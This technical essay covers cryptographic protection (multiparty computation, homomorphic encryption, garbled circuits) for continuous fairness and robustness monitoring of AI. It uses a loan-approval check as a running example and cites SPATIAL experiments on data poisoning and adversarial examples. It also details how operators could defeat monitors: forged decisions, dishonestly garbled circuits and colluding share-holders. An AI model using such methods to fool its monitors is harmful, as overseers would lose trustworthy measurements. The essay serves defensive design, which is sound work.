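# Securing continuous trustworthiness monitoring of AI with multiparty computation, homomorphic encryption and trusted execution environments

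## What continuous trustworthiness monitoring is and what it exposes

Continuous trustworthiness monitoring is the repeated measurement of how an AI system behaves once it is in use. It covers properties such as fairness (whether the system treats groups of people alike), robustness (whether it keeps working properly despite errors or attacks) and compliance with rules. Developers usually test for these before release, but the results describe the system only at the time of the test. Afterwards, the operator (the party that runs the system) may retrain the model, the customers may change, and a supplier may alter a data feed without telling anyone. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 academic and practitioner sources on the subject. It describes how a system can stay online and return technically valid answers while its accuracy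 or fairness gets worse, with no software error to reveal the decline.

The monitor is the party or program that takes the measurements. It may need access to the model itself, records about real people, and the systems used to build the model. This makes it a good target for anyone who wants to steal secrets or tamper with the measurements to make a bad system look good. Three families of tools could narrow this access: multiparty computation (protocols by which several parties compute a joint result without showing one another their inputs), homomorphic encryption (encryption that allows computing on the encrypted data) and trusted execution environments (hardware-isolated areas of a processor). How much each one helps depends on what the monitor needs to access and who might cheat.

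### AI sensors and dashboards

Much of the vocabulary comes from the University of Tartu in Estonia, where Flores (2024) predicted in *AI Sensors and Dashboards* that every application with AI in it will one day carry AI sensors and show their readings on a dashboard for people to inspect. An AI sensor is a software component that measures one trustworthiness property of an AI system over time, such as fairness or resilience to attack. The paper is a research vision and contains no experiment.

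Flores splits each sensor into a thin client inside the application, which makes the request, and a back-end server elsewhere, which runs the calculation. This is sound engineering, because heavy calculations do not slow the application down, one application can carry many sensors, and engineers can replace a metric on the server without touching the application when the legal concept of fairness changes. But the split also creates much of the exposure, because the material being measured has to travel to the server or the server has to fetch it from the application.

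Flores argues that a model's behaviour depends on the trained model, the data that went into it, and the pipeline, which is the chain of steps from collecting and cleaning data through training to deployment. Any step can go wrong, for example when a broken camera corrupts images or an attacker plants false records. Current practice is to examine the finished model, but Flores wants sensors at each step instead, often several of the same kind. In his fairness example, a sensor can check the raw data before training for statistical parity, meaning that favourable outcomes occur at the same rate in each group. Once the model is running, or after each update, another sensor can check equal opportunity, meaning that people who merit a favourable decision get one at the same rate in each group.

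Flores is right that a full set of sensors involves the model, data and pipeline, but the claim is too strong for individual sensors. A statistical parity check on a running system requires each person's decision and group, but not the model. An equal opportunity check requires knowing who merited a yes. For a loan, that means knowing who would have repaid, which nobody observes for applicants the lender turned away. Common explanation methods work largely by sending inputs to the model and recording the outputs, although Flores writes that explanation methods require an overview of the whole pipeline's execution. These differences matter a good deal when designing a protected monitor, because any access a metric doesn't require is access that nobody has to protect.

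Flores argues that sensors should take readings more often than the model updates, because attacks can happen between updates. Frequent readings use energy and slow the application, however, and he leaves the right rate to further research.

The dashboard is a second way into the system. In Flores's example of a model for bank loans, customers can look up how fair the model is, but only designated experts can act on feedback and change the model. Anyone who takes over an expert's account can therefore change the model as well as read about it. Flores acknowledges that people who tune a model may introduce biases or back doors.

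He discusses protection only briefly, writing that methods based on the three techniques "could be adopted", that they add computation, and that trusted execution environments restrict programming languages, software dependencies and storage. He does not work out which technique suits which sensor, or what any of them guarantees.

### The SPATIAL prototype

Flores and a large group of European partners built a monitor of the kind he describes, but without the cryptography. *The SPATIAL Architecture* (Ottun, Marasinghe and colleagues, 2024) presents it as a proof of concept from an EU research project. SPATIAL consists of small independent services behind a common gateway. An AI sensor in an application sends a request to the gateway, the gateway forwards it to the service for the metric in question, and the answer goes back to the dashboard. The version in the paper ran on six machines, one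 for the gateway and the others for three explanation services, a service that measures resilience to attack, and a service that trains models and reports ordinary metrics such as accuracy. Ottun's doctoral thesis, *Practical Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence with Human Oversight* (2025), lists further services, including fairness metrics, detection of stolen models and poisoned data, and the addition of privacy-preserving noise.

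In a typical session, as he describes it, a user uploads a dataset and trains a model on it, or uploads a finished model. SPATIAL then passes both the model and the data to the services that measure them, and whoever controls those servers can copy everything. The EU's research database CORDIS credits the project with a technique for securely replicating trusted execution environments in the cloud to keep both data and model private. The measurements below, however, are of ordinary services.

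Explanations are among the heaviest computations a monitor runs. LIME, one of the explanation services, explains a single decision by making many slightly altered copies of the input, recording how the model's answer changes, and fitting a simple model to those answers. The simple model shows which parts of the input mattered for inputs close to the original. For an image, LIME divides the picture into areas and ranks them by importance.

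SHAP divides the credit for a decision among the input features using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory. Suppose a loan model gives an average applicant a score of 0.46. Knowing only this applicant's income would move the score to 0.66, knowing only her debts would move it to 0.41, and knowing both gives 0.56. Income adds 0.20 if it is considered first and 0.15 if it is considered after debts, so SHAP credits it with the average, 0.175. Debts get the average of −0.05 and −0.10, which is −0.075. The two credits add up to 0.10, the difference between 0.46 and 0.56. With *n* features there are 2ⁿ combinations to consider, so practical versions use samples or shortcuts. LIME and the general-purpose form of SHAP both call the model many times for a single explanation, so any computation that a protection adds to each call is repeated many times too.

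Ottun and colleagues tested SPATIAL on an application that detects when an elderly person falls and then calls for help. They trained five types of model on 11,771 acceleration samples from 30 people, covering nine everyday activities and eight kinds of fall. They then simulated an attacker who can access the training data but does not know the model. To do this, they randomly flipped increasing shares of the training labels, from 1% to 50%, retrained the models and tested them on clean data. Before the attack, three of the models reached 97% accuracy, a decision tree 90% and logistic regression 73%. The average across all five fell from about 90% to 75% as the share of false labels rose. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, tolerated the most false labels. It was still 93% accurate when 30% of the labels were false, but became unusable at 40%.

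They also built an alarm signal from SHAP. For each fall in the test data, they looked up the five most similar recordings and measured how far apart the explanations were, since similar movements should have similar explanations. In a deep neural network, the explanations grew further apart as the poisoning increased. This gives some support to the idea that a sensor can detect tampering from a model's behaviour, but random flipping is a crude attack. The signal also depended on a clean test set, and an operator who has one with correct labels can detect this sort of damage from the drop in accuracy.

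A second trial, of an application that sorted network traffic into browsing, interactive use and video, gives a concrete reason to keep models secret. The researchers assumed an attacker who knows the model completely, and used that knowledge to compute small changes to the inputs that cause the model to make mistakes. A neural network's accuracy fell from 96% to 71%. Although the researchers computed the changes on the neural network alone, the accuracy of two other models, which add up the outputs of many decision trees, also fell, from 94% to 72% and from 94% to 54%. An attacker can therefore use a leaked model to develop attacks that also work on similar models. SHAP showed a shift in which features mattered, but Ottun and colleagues concede that this alone identified neither the cause nor the loss of performance.

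They also tested the services under load, using software that simulates many users at once. With 100 concurrent requests on tabular data (rows and columns, as in a loan file), a SHAP explanation took 228.6 milliseconds on average and a LIME explanation 243.4. The resilience metric took around 1,600 milliseconds. For images, LIME took at least a second even with only 5 to 25 concurrent requests, and the delay grew steadily with the number of users.

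In later tests, Ottun measured about 1,600 milliseconds for numerical fairness metrics, 16,900 for fairness charts, and 18,041 for simulating a poisoning attack with retraining. These times are best read as orders of magnitude, because the thesis also gives 1,600 and 16,900 for a different group of metrics. It describes the SHAP and LIME calls as lightweight requests, which leaves some doubt about how much fresh computation the fast times include.

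All of these figures are for monitoring without protection. Even so, Ottun and colleagues found the analysis too slow and resource-intensive for critical applications, and they recommend running the explanation services on separate machines. Whether it is too slow depends on the task. At 229 milliseconds each, explaining 1,000 loan decisions one after another would take just under four minutes, which is acceptable for a weekly report but far too long for a car.

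Laboratory evidence of this sort is better than much of what the field has. Naveed and colleagues' review includes 78 sources that present a monitoring approach or tool. Of these, 45 had no formal evaluation, 24 had offline or controlled tests, and nine had an evaluation in live production. No source covered an entire production system. Adding cryptography to a monitor therefore often protects a measurement whose value nobody has yet established in production.

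### Legal duties to monitor

In some cases, operators will have to monitor their AI systems whether or not the evidence is mature. Under the European Union's AI Act, providers of high-risk systems must collect and analyse data on how their systems perform throughout their lifetime, and organisations that use such systems must monitor their operation. Assessing whether a person is creditworthy counts as a high-risk use. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026), an amending law in force since 27 July 2026 postpones the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products.

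The usual reference in the United States is the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to *The SMART+ Framework for AI Systems* (2025), continuous monitoring belongs to the NIST framework's "manage" function, which covers detecting and responding to changes that undermine trustworthiness.

A requirement to monitor an AI system does not determine what to compute. Flores and Ottun both describe a mismatch between legal and technical notions of trustworthiness. A law may require fairness, for example, but engineers have several metrics for it. Somebody has to choose a metric and a limit. These form the specification, which is the rule or threshold the monitor checks the system against.

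### The running example: a lender and a five-point limit

For example, a lender's model might decide 1,000 loan applications a week. The lender knows its decisions but not whether each applicant belongs to group A or group B. A separate agency holds that information and does not want to hand it over. The specification requires the two groups' approval rates to differ by no more than five percentage points.

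| | Applications | Approved | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 600 | 300 | 50% |
| Group B | 400 | 160 | 40% |
| Total | 1,000 | 460 | 46% |

The gap is 10 points, twice what the specification permits, and the correct verdict for the week is a fail.

For each applicant, *d* is 1 if approved and 0 if rejected, and *g* is 1 for a member of group A and 0 for a member of group B. Multiplying *d* by *g* for each applicant and adding up the products gives the number of approvals in group A, here 300. The other counts follow by addition and subtraction. To avoid division, the monitor can, instead of comparing 300/600 with 160/400, check whether 300 × 400 − 160 × 600, which is 24,000, exceeds 5% of 600 × 400, which is 12,000. If either group could have the higher approval rate, it uses the absolute value of the difference. A spreadsheet could do all this instantly on open data, and the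 only difficulty is that *d* belongs to the lender and *g* to the agency.

The check measures only the gap in approval rates. It does not show why the gap arises or that the lender discriminates, since the groups may differ in income or existing debts. A single week's result is also inconclusive. With groups of this size, a lender that approved both at the same underlying rate of 46% would still show a gap of more than five percentage points in about one week in eight by chance. A sensible regulator would therefore look at several weeks, which means repeating the check and publishing more results.

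### The parties and their motives

The lender is the operator, and the applicants are the data subjects, the people the records describe. The monitor might be an auditor appointed by the regulator, and it probably rents its computers from a cloud company, the infrastructure owner. Each of these parties has something to protect, and most have some reason to interfere with the monitoring.

| Party | What it may want to hide | What it could falsify |
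|---|---|---|
| Operator (the lender) | The model, the training data, individual decisions | The decisions or the model that it shows the monitor |
| Holder of group data (the agency) | Each applicant's group | Group labels |
| Monitor (the auditor) | The specification, if it is secret; its test cases | The verdict |
| Data subjects (the applicants) | Their finances and group membership | Details in their own applications |
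| Infrastructure owner (the cloud company) | Weaknesses in its own security | The monitoring program, its memory or its output |

A lender that faces a fine has an obvious interest in a passing verdict, and an auditor paid by the lender has a weaker interest in the same result. The cloud company may not care about the verdict, but one dishonest employee with access to the machines can still compromise the monitoring. Parties can also collude. Even if a scheme ensures that each party learns nothing alone, an auditor can defeat it by passing the agency's list to the lender.

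Ottun sorts attacks on machine learning by what they threaten: confidentiality, integrity (the system behaves as it should) or availability (it answers in time). His list includes poisoned training data, stolen models, and compromised software libraries and deployment platforms. Monitoring calls for five more specific requirements, because these categories combine problems that need different remedies. Integrity, for example, covers both a wrong calculation and a correct calculation on false data.

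1. *Confidentiality of inputs*: no party learns anything about another party's model, data or records beyond what the agreed result implies. This fails if the agency simply sends its list to the lender, who then knows the group of every applicant and can use it in next week's decisions.
2. *Confidentiality of the specification*: where the rule is secret, the operator learns no more about it than the verdicts give away. This fails if the lender finds out that the monitor examines only loans above a certain size and corrects its behaviour for those loans alone.
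3. *Correct computation*: the reported result is what the agreed calculation yields on the inputs that the parties supplied. This fails if an employee of the cloud company changes the program so that it reports a pass whatever the figures are.
4. *Input authenticity*: what the monitor measures is the model and data really in use. This fails if the lender reports 20 rejected applicants from group B as approved, which lifts that group to 180 out of 400, or 45%, and brings the gap down to exactly the permitted five points.
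5. *Limited output leakage*: the published results reveal no more about the protected inputs than the parties have agreed to accept. This fails if the monitor publishes approval rates in a week when group B's rate is zero, because the lender then knows that everyone it approved belongs to group A.

The forgery under input authenticity requires false entries for 2% of the applications. The lender does not hold the group labels, so it would have to guess which rejected applicants belong to group B, perhaps from postcodes or names. This makes the fraud harder but still possible, because the lender can make up for some wrong guesses by inventing more approvals.

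### Security as comparison with an ideal third party

The standard cryptographic definition of "learns nothing else" compares the real protocol with an imaginary arrangement that relies on a perfectly honest and discreet third party. The lender gives this party its decisions, and the agency gives it its list. The third party computes the gap, announces pass or fail, and forgets everything. Nobody can be sure of finding such a party, so the protocol has to replace it. The protocol is secure if an attacker can achieve nothing against it that the attacker could not also achieve in the imaginary arrangement.

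Let *x* be the lender's decisions, *y* the agency's list and *f*(*x*, *y*) the verdict. The lender's view is everything it receives and computes during the protocol. The protocol protects the agency against a lender that only listens if there is an efficient program, called the simulator, that takes only *x* and *f*(*x*, *y*) and, for every *x* and *y*, produces a fake view that no efficient test can tell from the real one. Because the simulator never has *y*, its success means that the real messages gave the lender no usable information about *y* beyond the verdict.

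A semi-honest adversary follows the protocol but tries to learn more than it should from the messages. A malicious adversary may also deviate from the protocol, for example by sending malformed messages or changing its numbers halfway through. Against a malicious adversary, the definition must cover results as well as secrets. Whatever the attacker does, the honest parties must receive outputs that the ideal third party could also have given them. That third party always computes *f* correctly, so the definition also guarantees correct computation. It covers confidentiality of the specification too, because the monitor can submit a secret threshold as another input.

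The comparison does not cover input authenticity or output leakage. An honest third party cannot tell whether the lender's list is true, so if the lender invents 20 approvals, they go undetected in the ideal arrangement just as they do in a real protocol. The third party also announces whatever the parties agreed to have announced, however revealing. A proof of security in this sense can therefore be valid for a monitor that works on forged data and publishes too much, and both problems need separate measures.

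Designers choose which adversary to assume by judging how each party is likely to behave. The agency gains little from a false verdict, so it may be reasonable to treat it as semi-honest. Treating the lender that way is hard to justify, because the check exists in case the lender misbehaves. A designer may still do it, since protection against malicious parties usually requires more computation and communication. A malicious lender can also stop responding partway through the protocol. Many protocols cannot prevent this, and their security definitions allow it, so the rules for the weekly check have to count a missing report as a failed one.

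## Monitoring on secret-shared data: multiparty computation

The lender's weekly check consists of one multiplication for each applicant, a few sums and a comparison with the limit. Multiparty computation (MPC) can do this without revealing any applicant's group to the lender or any applicant's decision to the agency. For this kind of arithmetic, MPC usually splits each value into secret shares, random-looking pieces that reveal nothing until enough of them are combined, and computes on the shares.

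### Adding and multiplying secret shares

Additive sharing uses clock arithmetic. On a clock with 100 positions, numbered 0 to 99, the number 101 is the same as 1. Suppose an applicant belongs to group A, so *g* is 1. The agency picks a random number, say 37, keeps it as its own share, and sends the lender 64. The two shares add up to 101, which is 1 on this clock. The lender cannot work out the group from the 64, however much computing power it has, because if *g* had been 0, the agency would have sent the same 64 after picking 36, and 36 was just as likely as 37.

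Once numbers are shared, the parties can add them without exchanging any messages. Suppose the next applicant belongs to group B, so *g* is 0, and the agency keeps 82 and sends 18 to the lender. To count the members of group A among the two applicants, the agency adds its own shares (37 + 82 = 119, or 19 on the clock) and the lender adds its own (64 + 18 = 82). The results are shares of the right answer, because 19 + 82 = 101, which is 1 on the clock. Adding the shares for 1,000 applicants would need no messages either, nor would multiplying a shared number by one that both parties know. Real systems use a far larger clock, often with 2⁶⁴ positions, so that totals do not wrap around.

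Multiplying two secret values is harder, because each party's share of *d* must be multiplied by the other party's share of *g*. Donald Beaver's 1991 method does this using a triple prepared in advance, which consists of two random numbers *a* and *b* and their product *c*. Each party holds a share of all three numbers, but neither knows the numbers themselves. In this example, the lender has approved an applicant from group A, so the product should be 1.

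| | Value | Lender's share | Agency's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| *d* (decision) | 1 | 45 | 56 |
| *g* (group) | 1 | 64 | 37 |
| *a* | 7 | 30 | 77 |
| *b* | 12 | 95 | 17 |
| *c* = *ab* | 84 | 50 | 34 |

1. Each party subtracts its share of *a* from its share of *d*. The lender gets 15 and the agency 79. They exchange these numbers and add them, so both now know that *e* = *d* − *a* = 94.
2. They do the same with *g* and *b*. The lender gets 69 and the agency 20, so *f* = *g* − *b* = 89.
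3. Since *d* = *a* + *e* and *g* = *b* + *f*, the product *dg* equals *c* + *eb* + *fa* + *ef*. Both parties know *e* and *f*, so each can work out its share of this sum alone, and the lender also adds *ef*. The lender ends up with 16 and the agency with 85.

The shares 16 and 85 add up to 101, which is 1 modulo 100. The exchanged numbers *e* and *f* reveal nothing about the private inputs, because the unknown *a* and *b* mask those inputs completely. This holds only if the parties use each triple once. If they used the same *a* for two applicants, the agency could tell from the difference between the two values of *e* whether the lender had treated the applicants differently.

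The lender and the agency therefore need 1,000 triples a week. The triples do not depend on the data, so they can be ready before any applications arrive. A third party such as the auditor can supply them, or the two parties can generate them together with heavier cryptography.

### The weekly check on shares

The lender and the agency perform one secure multiplication per applicant. Each then adds up its shares of the products to get a share of 300, the number of approvals in group A. They get shares of the other counts by addition and subtraction, which each can do without communicating with the other.

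The final test is the one without division, with both sides multiplied by 20 to keep to whole numbers:

20 × |300 × 400 − 160 × 600| > 600 × 400.

The left side is 480,000 and the right side 240,000, so the check raises the alarm. Computing the two sides takes three more secure multiplications. The parties can avoid computing the absolute value by making two comparisons, one for each direction. They then send their shares of the result, a single bit, to the auditor, who adds them and learns the verdict. The totals stay in shares throughout. If the lender is not supposed to know the verdict, the agency withholds its share of the result from the lender.

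### Why comparisons cost more than sums

Shares do not preserve the order of the values they represent. In the example above, the agency holds 37 for a label of 1 and 82 for a label of 0, so its larger share belongs to the smaller value. To compare two secret numbers, the parties have to work with the numbers' binary digits while keeping those digits secret.

*Distributed Privacy-Preserving Monitoring* (Karimi, Thejaswini and colleagues, 2026) describes a common method for converting shares of a secret number *x* into shares of its binary digits. The parties prepare a random number *r* and hold shares of it and of each of its binary digits. They add *r* to *x* and reveal only the sum, which looks random. They then subtract *r* from the sum digit by digit, using their shares of *r*'s digits, to obtain shares of the digits of *x*. Once the parties hold shares of the digits of two numbers, they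 can compare the numbers starting from the most significant digit.

This is an example of share conversion, in which the parties turn one kind of share into another without revealing the value. Clock shares suit sums and products, while shares of single bits suit comparisons and logical rules. If the parties already have a triple, a multiplication takes one exchange of messages. To compare *n*-bit numbers, they send an amount of data proportional to *n*, over a number of exchanges that grows with the logarithm of *n*. The weekly check has only two comparisons, so this extra communication hardly matters. A specification that compared every applicant's income with a threshold would need 1,000 comparisons.

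### Garbled circuits

Garbled circuits, which go back to Andrew Yao's work in the 1980s, avoid these conversions by breaking the whole calculation into yes-or-no gates from the start. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, so with *d* and *g* as inputs it outputs *dg*.

To garble this gate, the lender chooses two random keys for each wire, one standing for 0 and the other for 1. It encrypts the correct output key under each of the four possible pairs of input keys, shuffles the four ciphertexts and sends them to the agency. It also sends the key for its actual decision. The agency cannot tell whether this key stands for 0 or 1, because both keys are random strings.

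The agency also needs the key for its own *g*, and has to get it without revealing *g* to the lender. They use oblivious transfer, a protocol in which the lender offers both keys and the agency receives the one it chooses. The lender does not learn which key the agency chose, and the agency learns nothing about the other key. With one key for each input, the agency can decrypt exactly one of the four ciphertexts, which contains the key for the next gate. The agency continues this way to the end of the circuit, where the lender reveals which final key means 0 and which means 1.

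A garbled circuit needs only a few exchanges of messages however long the calculation is, whereas secret sharing needs one for every layer of multiplications. But addition, which needs no messages in secret sharing, takes several gates per binary digit in a garbled circuit, and the lender has to send ciphertexts for the gates. The weekly check consists mostly of sums and products, so secret sharing suits it better. Garbled circuits do better where the connection is slow or the specification contains many comparisons. Each garbled circuit can be used only once, because an agency with keys for two sets of inputs could open ciphertexts it was not meant to read.

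### Specifications that depend on earlier events

A single bad week can be due to chance, so a sensible specification might raise the alarm only after three bad weeks out of eight. The monitor then has to keep a record of earlier weeks, which the parties may not want anyone to see.

*Privacy-Preserving Runtime Verification* (Henzinger, Karimi and Thejaswini, 2025) adapts garbled circuits to this problem. It describes a specification as a stored state, a rule for updating the state after each observation, and a rule for raising a flag. For the lender, the state would be the last eight weeks' results.

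The operator garbles a new circuit for each observation and sends it to the monitor in a single message. The monitor evaluates the circuit and obtains the updated state as a set of keys. The operator builds the next circuit to accept those keys as input. Neither party knows the state, because the operator knows what each key means but not which ones the monitor obtained, and the monitor doesn't know what its keys mean. After a setup phase, the monitor learns one bit per observation, and the operator learns nothing unless the monitor tells it to stop.

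In a second version, the specification is secret too. Henzinger and colleagues justify this with the case of Mid Staffordshire, an English hospital trust where pursuing financial targets led to the neglect of patients. But the operator still has to garble the circuit, which is difficult without being allowed to see it.

Their solution is to build the rule entirely from NAND gates (AND gates with the output reversed), which can form any circuit, and to hide how the gates connect. The monitor picks a random element *h* of a mathematical group for each gate's output. For each wire that this output feeds, it picks a random power *t* and gives the operator *hᵗ*. Under a standard cryptographic assumption (decisional Diffie–Hellman), the operator cannot tell which *hᵗ* comes from which *h*. The operator then makes the keys by raising all the elements to one secret power for 0 and another for 1.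 When the monitor obtains an output key, it raises that key to the power *t* to get the right input key for the next gate. The operator learns how many gates there are but not what they compute.

Raising elements to large powers takes time, and the operator does most of this work. Henzinger and colleagues tested a rule that type B employees in an office building must never outnumber type A employees, and a rule that nobody may lock or unlock the same lock in a computer program twice in a row. Both parties ran on one personal computer, so there was no real network delay. Each observation took 18.94 seconds for the office rule (7,127 gates) and 19.96 seconds for the lock rule (5,700 gates). Simpler rules about blood sugar took about a quarter of a second. Twenty seconds is fast enough for a weekly loan check but too slow for a system that needs checking every second.

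The protocol assumes semi-honest parties, which is a more serious problem for the lender's case. The operator garbles the circuit, so a dishonest lender could garble a different one that never raises the flag. Henzinger and colleagues suggest moving to protocols that catch cheating with some probability each time, since the monitor runs many times. If a cheating lender had a 50% chance of being caught each week, its chance of going undetected for ten weeks would be about 1 in 1,000.

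### Splitting the monitor among several computers

Karimi and colleagues, who include all three authors of the earlier protocol, make monitoring much faster by replacing the single monitor with several computers. Each observation goes through the same steps:

1. The operator splits its output into shares and sends one share to each monitor computer.
2. The computers, which already hold shares of the stored state, jointly compute shares of the flag and of the new state.
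3. They open the flag and nothing else. If it signals a violation, the protocol stops. Otherwise they keep their shares of the new state for the next observation.

The operator's only cryptographic task is to split its output into secret shares. In this design it learns the verdict, whereas in Henzinger and colleagues' protocol only the monitor does. All the monitor computers know the specification, so any single host can reveal it to the lender.

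Karimi and colleagues describe their security assumption both as one honest computer and as an honest majority, which differ when there are three computers. Their theorems require only one honest computer, but they apply only to sharing schemes in which any incomplete set of shares reveals nothing, such as additive sharing. The system they timed instead uses Shamir's secret sharing with three computers, of which at most one may be corrupt. The reported speeds are therefore for a system that needs an honest majority, or two of the three computers.

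Shamir's scheme shows why they might accept this. To share a secret among three computers, the operator draws a line with a random slope that meets the vertical axis at the secret value, and gives each computer one point on the line. One point is compatible with every possible secret, but two points fix the line, so any two computers can recover the secret. When each computer multiplies the heights of its points for two secrets, the results lie on a parabola. Three points fix a parabola, so the three computers have just enough to recover the product. To keep the secret from two colluding computers, the operator would have to hide it on a parabola instead of a line, and a product would then lie on a curve of degree four, which takes five points to fix.

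They tested the office and lock rules, a blood sugar rule from earlier work, and a new rule that a car must stay inside a growing sphere. For the sphere rule, they used far more than three dimensions to make the arithmetic heavier.

| Case study | Size | Time per step | Data per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office doors | 10 doors | 0.070 s | 0.013 MB |
| | 1,000 doors | 0.177 s | 0.583 MB |
| Locks | 100 locks | 0.161 s | 0.357 MB |
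| | 1,000 locks | 1.270 s | 3.564 MB |
| Car in a sphere | 4 dimensions | 0.063 s | 0.956 MB |
| | 1,024 dimensions | 0.176 s | 25.592 MB |
| Blood sugar | one reading | 0.078 s | 0.002 MB |

The table shows the difference between sums and comparisons. The office rule adds up the counts from all the doors and then makes one comparison, so it needs 247 bit triples whether there are 10 doors or 1,000. The lock rule has a logical test for every lock, so the number of bit triples rises from 12,700 for 100 locks to 127,000 for 1,000. The weekly loan check resembles the office rule, and with about 1,000 secure multiplications it should take no more than a second or so on similar machines.

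Karimi and colleagues claim a speed-up of two to three orders of magnitude over the garbled-circuit protocol. Their figures are 100 to 250 times for the office rule but 14 to 112 times for the locks, where the claim is too strong. The low figures may understate the speed-up, because they appear to come from dividing the same 18 seconds for the older protocol by each of the new protocol's times, although the older protocol also slows down on larger specifications. On the blood sugar rule, the new protocol only matches the faster of two earlier methods based on homomorphic encryption. Much of the gain over the garbled-circuit protocol comes from a change in assumptions. The garbled-circuit protocol works with one monitor, while the new protocol works only if the monitor's computers don't share what they hold.

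### Collusion

The main objection to secret sharing is that two holders of additive shares can pool them to recover the secret, and the protocol leaves no trace that they did.

Collusion is hardly a problem when the lender and the agency run the check between themselves, because each is protecting its own data from the other. The agency could still give its list to the lender, but no protocol can prevent that. Collusion matters when parties other than the data owners hold the shares. Applicants who split their group labels between the lender and an auditor depend on the two not cooperating. The party that hands out the triples must also be trusted not to collude. If an auditor tells the lender the value of *b* for each applicant, the lender can add it to *g* − *b*, which it already knows, and recover every label.

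Continuous monitoring makes this worse, because the same hosts hold shares for years. Two hosts that are honest today may later merge, or an attacker may break into one this year and the other next year. Deleting old shares reduces the danger, but a specification that depends on old data limits how much the hosts can delete.

The usual way to reduce the risk of collusion is to choose hosts with different owners and interests. Three virtual machines at one cloud company count as one host for this purpose, and an auditor paid by the lender is not very independent. Adding hosts can help if the sharing scheme then requires more of them to collude, but it also adds communication. With additive sharing, the check stops if any host goes offline, so each added host is another possible point of failure.

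Another option is to use protocols that are secure against malicious parties. Karimi and colleagues name two, SPDZ and MASCOT, but don't report running times for them. In these protocols, the parties also hold shares of a secret key *k*, and each shared value *x* comes with a shared tag *kx*. To avoid detection, a party that adds 5 to its share of *x* would also have to add 5*k* to its share of the tag, but it doesn't know *k*. The others notice the mismatch and stop. The tags roughly double the storage and the arithmetic during the check, and the parties have to prepare the triples with much heavier cryptography.

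These protocols can keep the inputs secret as long as one party is honest, so they protect against collusion among some of the hosts but not all of them. With two shareholders, the lender needs only one dishonest partner to recover the inputs.

### Fairness measurement in research and in companies

*Blind Justice* (Kilbertus, Gascón and colleagues, 2018) applied MPC to fairness before any of the monitoring protocols above. Each user splits a sensitive attribute, such as race, into two additive shares and sends one to the company that built the model and the other to a regulator. The company and the regulator can then check whether the ratio of acceptance rates between groups is high enough, without either seeing anyone's attribute and without the regulator seeing the model. They can also train a model under this constraint, or check whether an individual decision came from the certified model.

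The security proof assumes semi-honest parties that do not collude. Kilbertus and colleagues write that more sophisticated protocols would be required if collusion were a concern. But with only two shareholders, no protocol can protect the data if both collude, so the scheme would need more shareholders or would have to involve the users themselves. Kilbertus and colleagues considered making all users parties to the computation but rejected the idea because it would be far less efficient and all users would have to be online at once.

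Companies have since built similar systems. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta and Airbnb both measure racial disparities with the help of outside facilitators. It also describes the system in use at LinkedIn, where only about 6% of US members have stated their race or ethnicity. For the rest, LinkedIn uses surnames, locations and census tables to estimate the probability that a member belongs to each group, and counts each member fractionally towards every group.

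One LinkedIn team holds these probabilities, and another holds the rankings and outcomes of the product under test. The teams match their records using identifiers that both have encrypted. The first team then uses a limited form of homomorphic encryption to compute group averages on the second team's encrypted values. In tests on artificial data, the results were within 0.0003 of the correct values. Measurements of two real ranking systems showed no statistically significant disparities. Osoba and colleagues report that testing the two-party software cost at least ten times as much as testing comparable single-party software, mainly because many bugs appear only when the parties interact.

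One step of the LinkedIn protocol looks weaker than Osoba and colleagues suggest. To avoid dividing encrypted numbers, the first team multiplies the top and bottom of each fraction by the same random number, and the second team decrypts both results and divides. Osoba and colleagues write that this reveals the ratio but neither of the two original numbers. But if the fraction is 301/600 and the random number is 13, the second team sees 3,913 and 7,800. The greatest common divisor of these is 13, so the team can recover 301 and 600. This exposes group totals, not individual records, but small totals can be sensitive too.

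The larger limitation is that both parties belong to LinkedIn. They run as separate jobs on one computing cluster and exchange files through a shared file system. Splitting the work this way protects members against a curious employee or a break-in at one team, but it gives outsiders no assurance against the company, since the same management controls both parties.

He, Baranowska and colleagues (2026), in *Co-designing for Compliance*, tried to bring in an independent party for a European recruitment platform, partly for legal reasons. They read the AI Act as allowing the use of sensitive data to correct bias in training and testing but not in monitoring after release, so the monitor needs consent under data protection law. Job applicants can't easily refuse a potential employer, so a trusted third party asks them instead, once they know the outcome of their application. The third party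 splits each answer into two shares, sends one to the platform and keeps the other. For applicants who decline, it splits a dummy value instead, so the platform cannot tell who took part.

The platform ran the measurement on 1,778,532 applications from the first half of 2024 in about 46 minutes, on a cluster of up to 12 machines. This is good evidence that the computing requirements are manageable. The platform simulated the third party internally and used ages and genders that it already held, so the run did not test the separation between the parties. The design also relies on the third party to delete the answers after splitting them. In Kilbertus and colleagues' scheme, the users split the values themselves, so nobody else ever has them unsplit.

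*When Feasibility of Fairness Audits Relies on Willingness to Share Data* (2026) identifies several practical difficulties, including finding a third party that people trust, explaining the protocol well enough for them to give meaningful consent, and getting a representative sample. An unrepresentative sample can easily change the result. Suppose that half of the 240 rejected applicants in group B decline to state their group, and everyone else answers. The check would then find 160 approvals among 280 members of group B, or 57%, against 50% for group A. It would still raise an alarm, but it would flag group A as disadvantaged, even though group B's true approval rate is only 40%.

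## Monitoring on encrypted data: homomorphic encryption

Multiparty computation requires the parties to exchange messages throughout the calculation, and it no longer keeps the data private if the wrong parties pool their shares. With homomorphic encryption (HE), one party encrypts its data, another computes on the ciphertexts without being able to read them, and whoever holds the secret key decrypts the result. In the weekly check, the agency could encrypt its list of groups and the lender could do the whole calculation. HE takes more computation, and the designer has to decide who holds the key and how the key holder can check that the other party did the right calculation.

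### Noise and bootstrapping

Most current schemes hide a value behind a random-looking mask and a little noise. A toy version uses a secret key of 7 and counts on a clock with 1,000 positions, so 2,891 becomes 891. To encrypt a digit *m*, the agency picks a random number *a* and a small noise *e*, and calculates *b* = 7*a* + 100*m* + *e*. If *m* is 1, *a* is 413 and *e* is 3, then 7*a* is 891 on the clock and *b* is 994. The ciphertext is the pair (413, 994). To decrypt it, the agency multiplies 413 by 7 to get 891 again and subtracts that from 994. This leaves 103, which rounds to 100, so *m* is 1.

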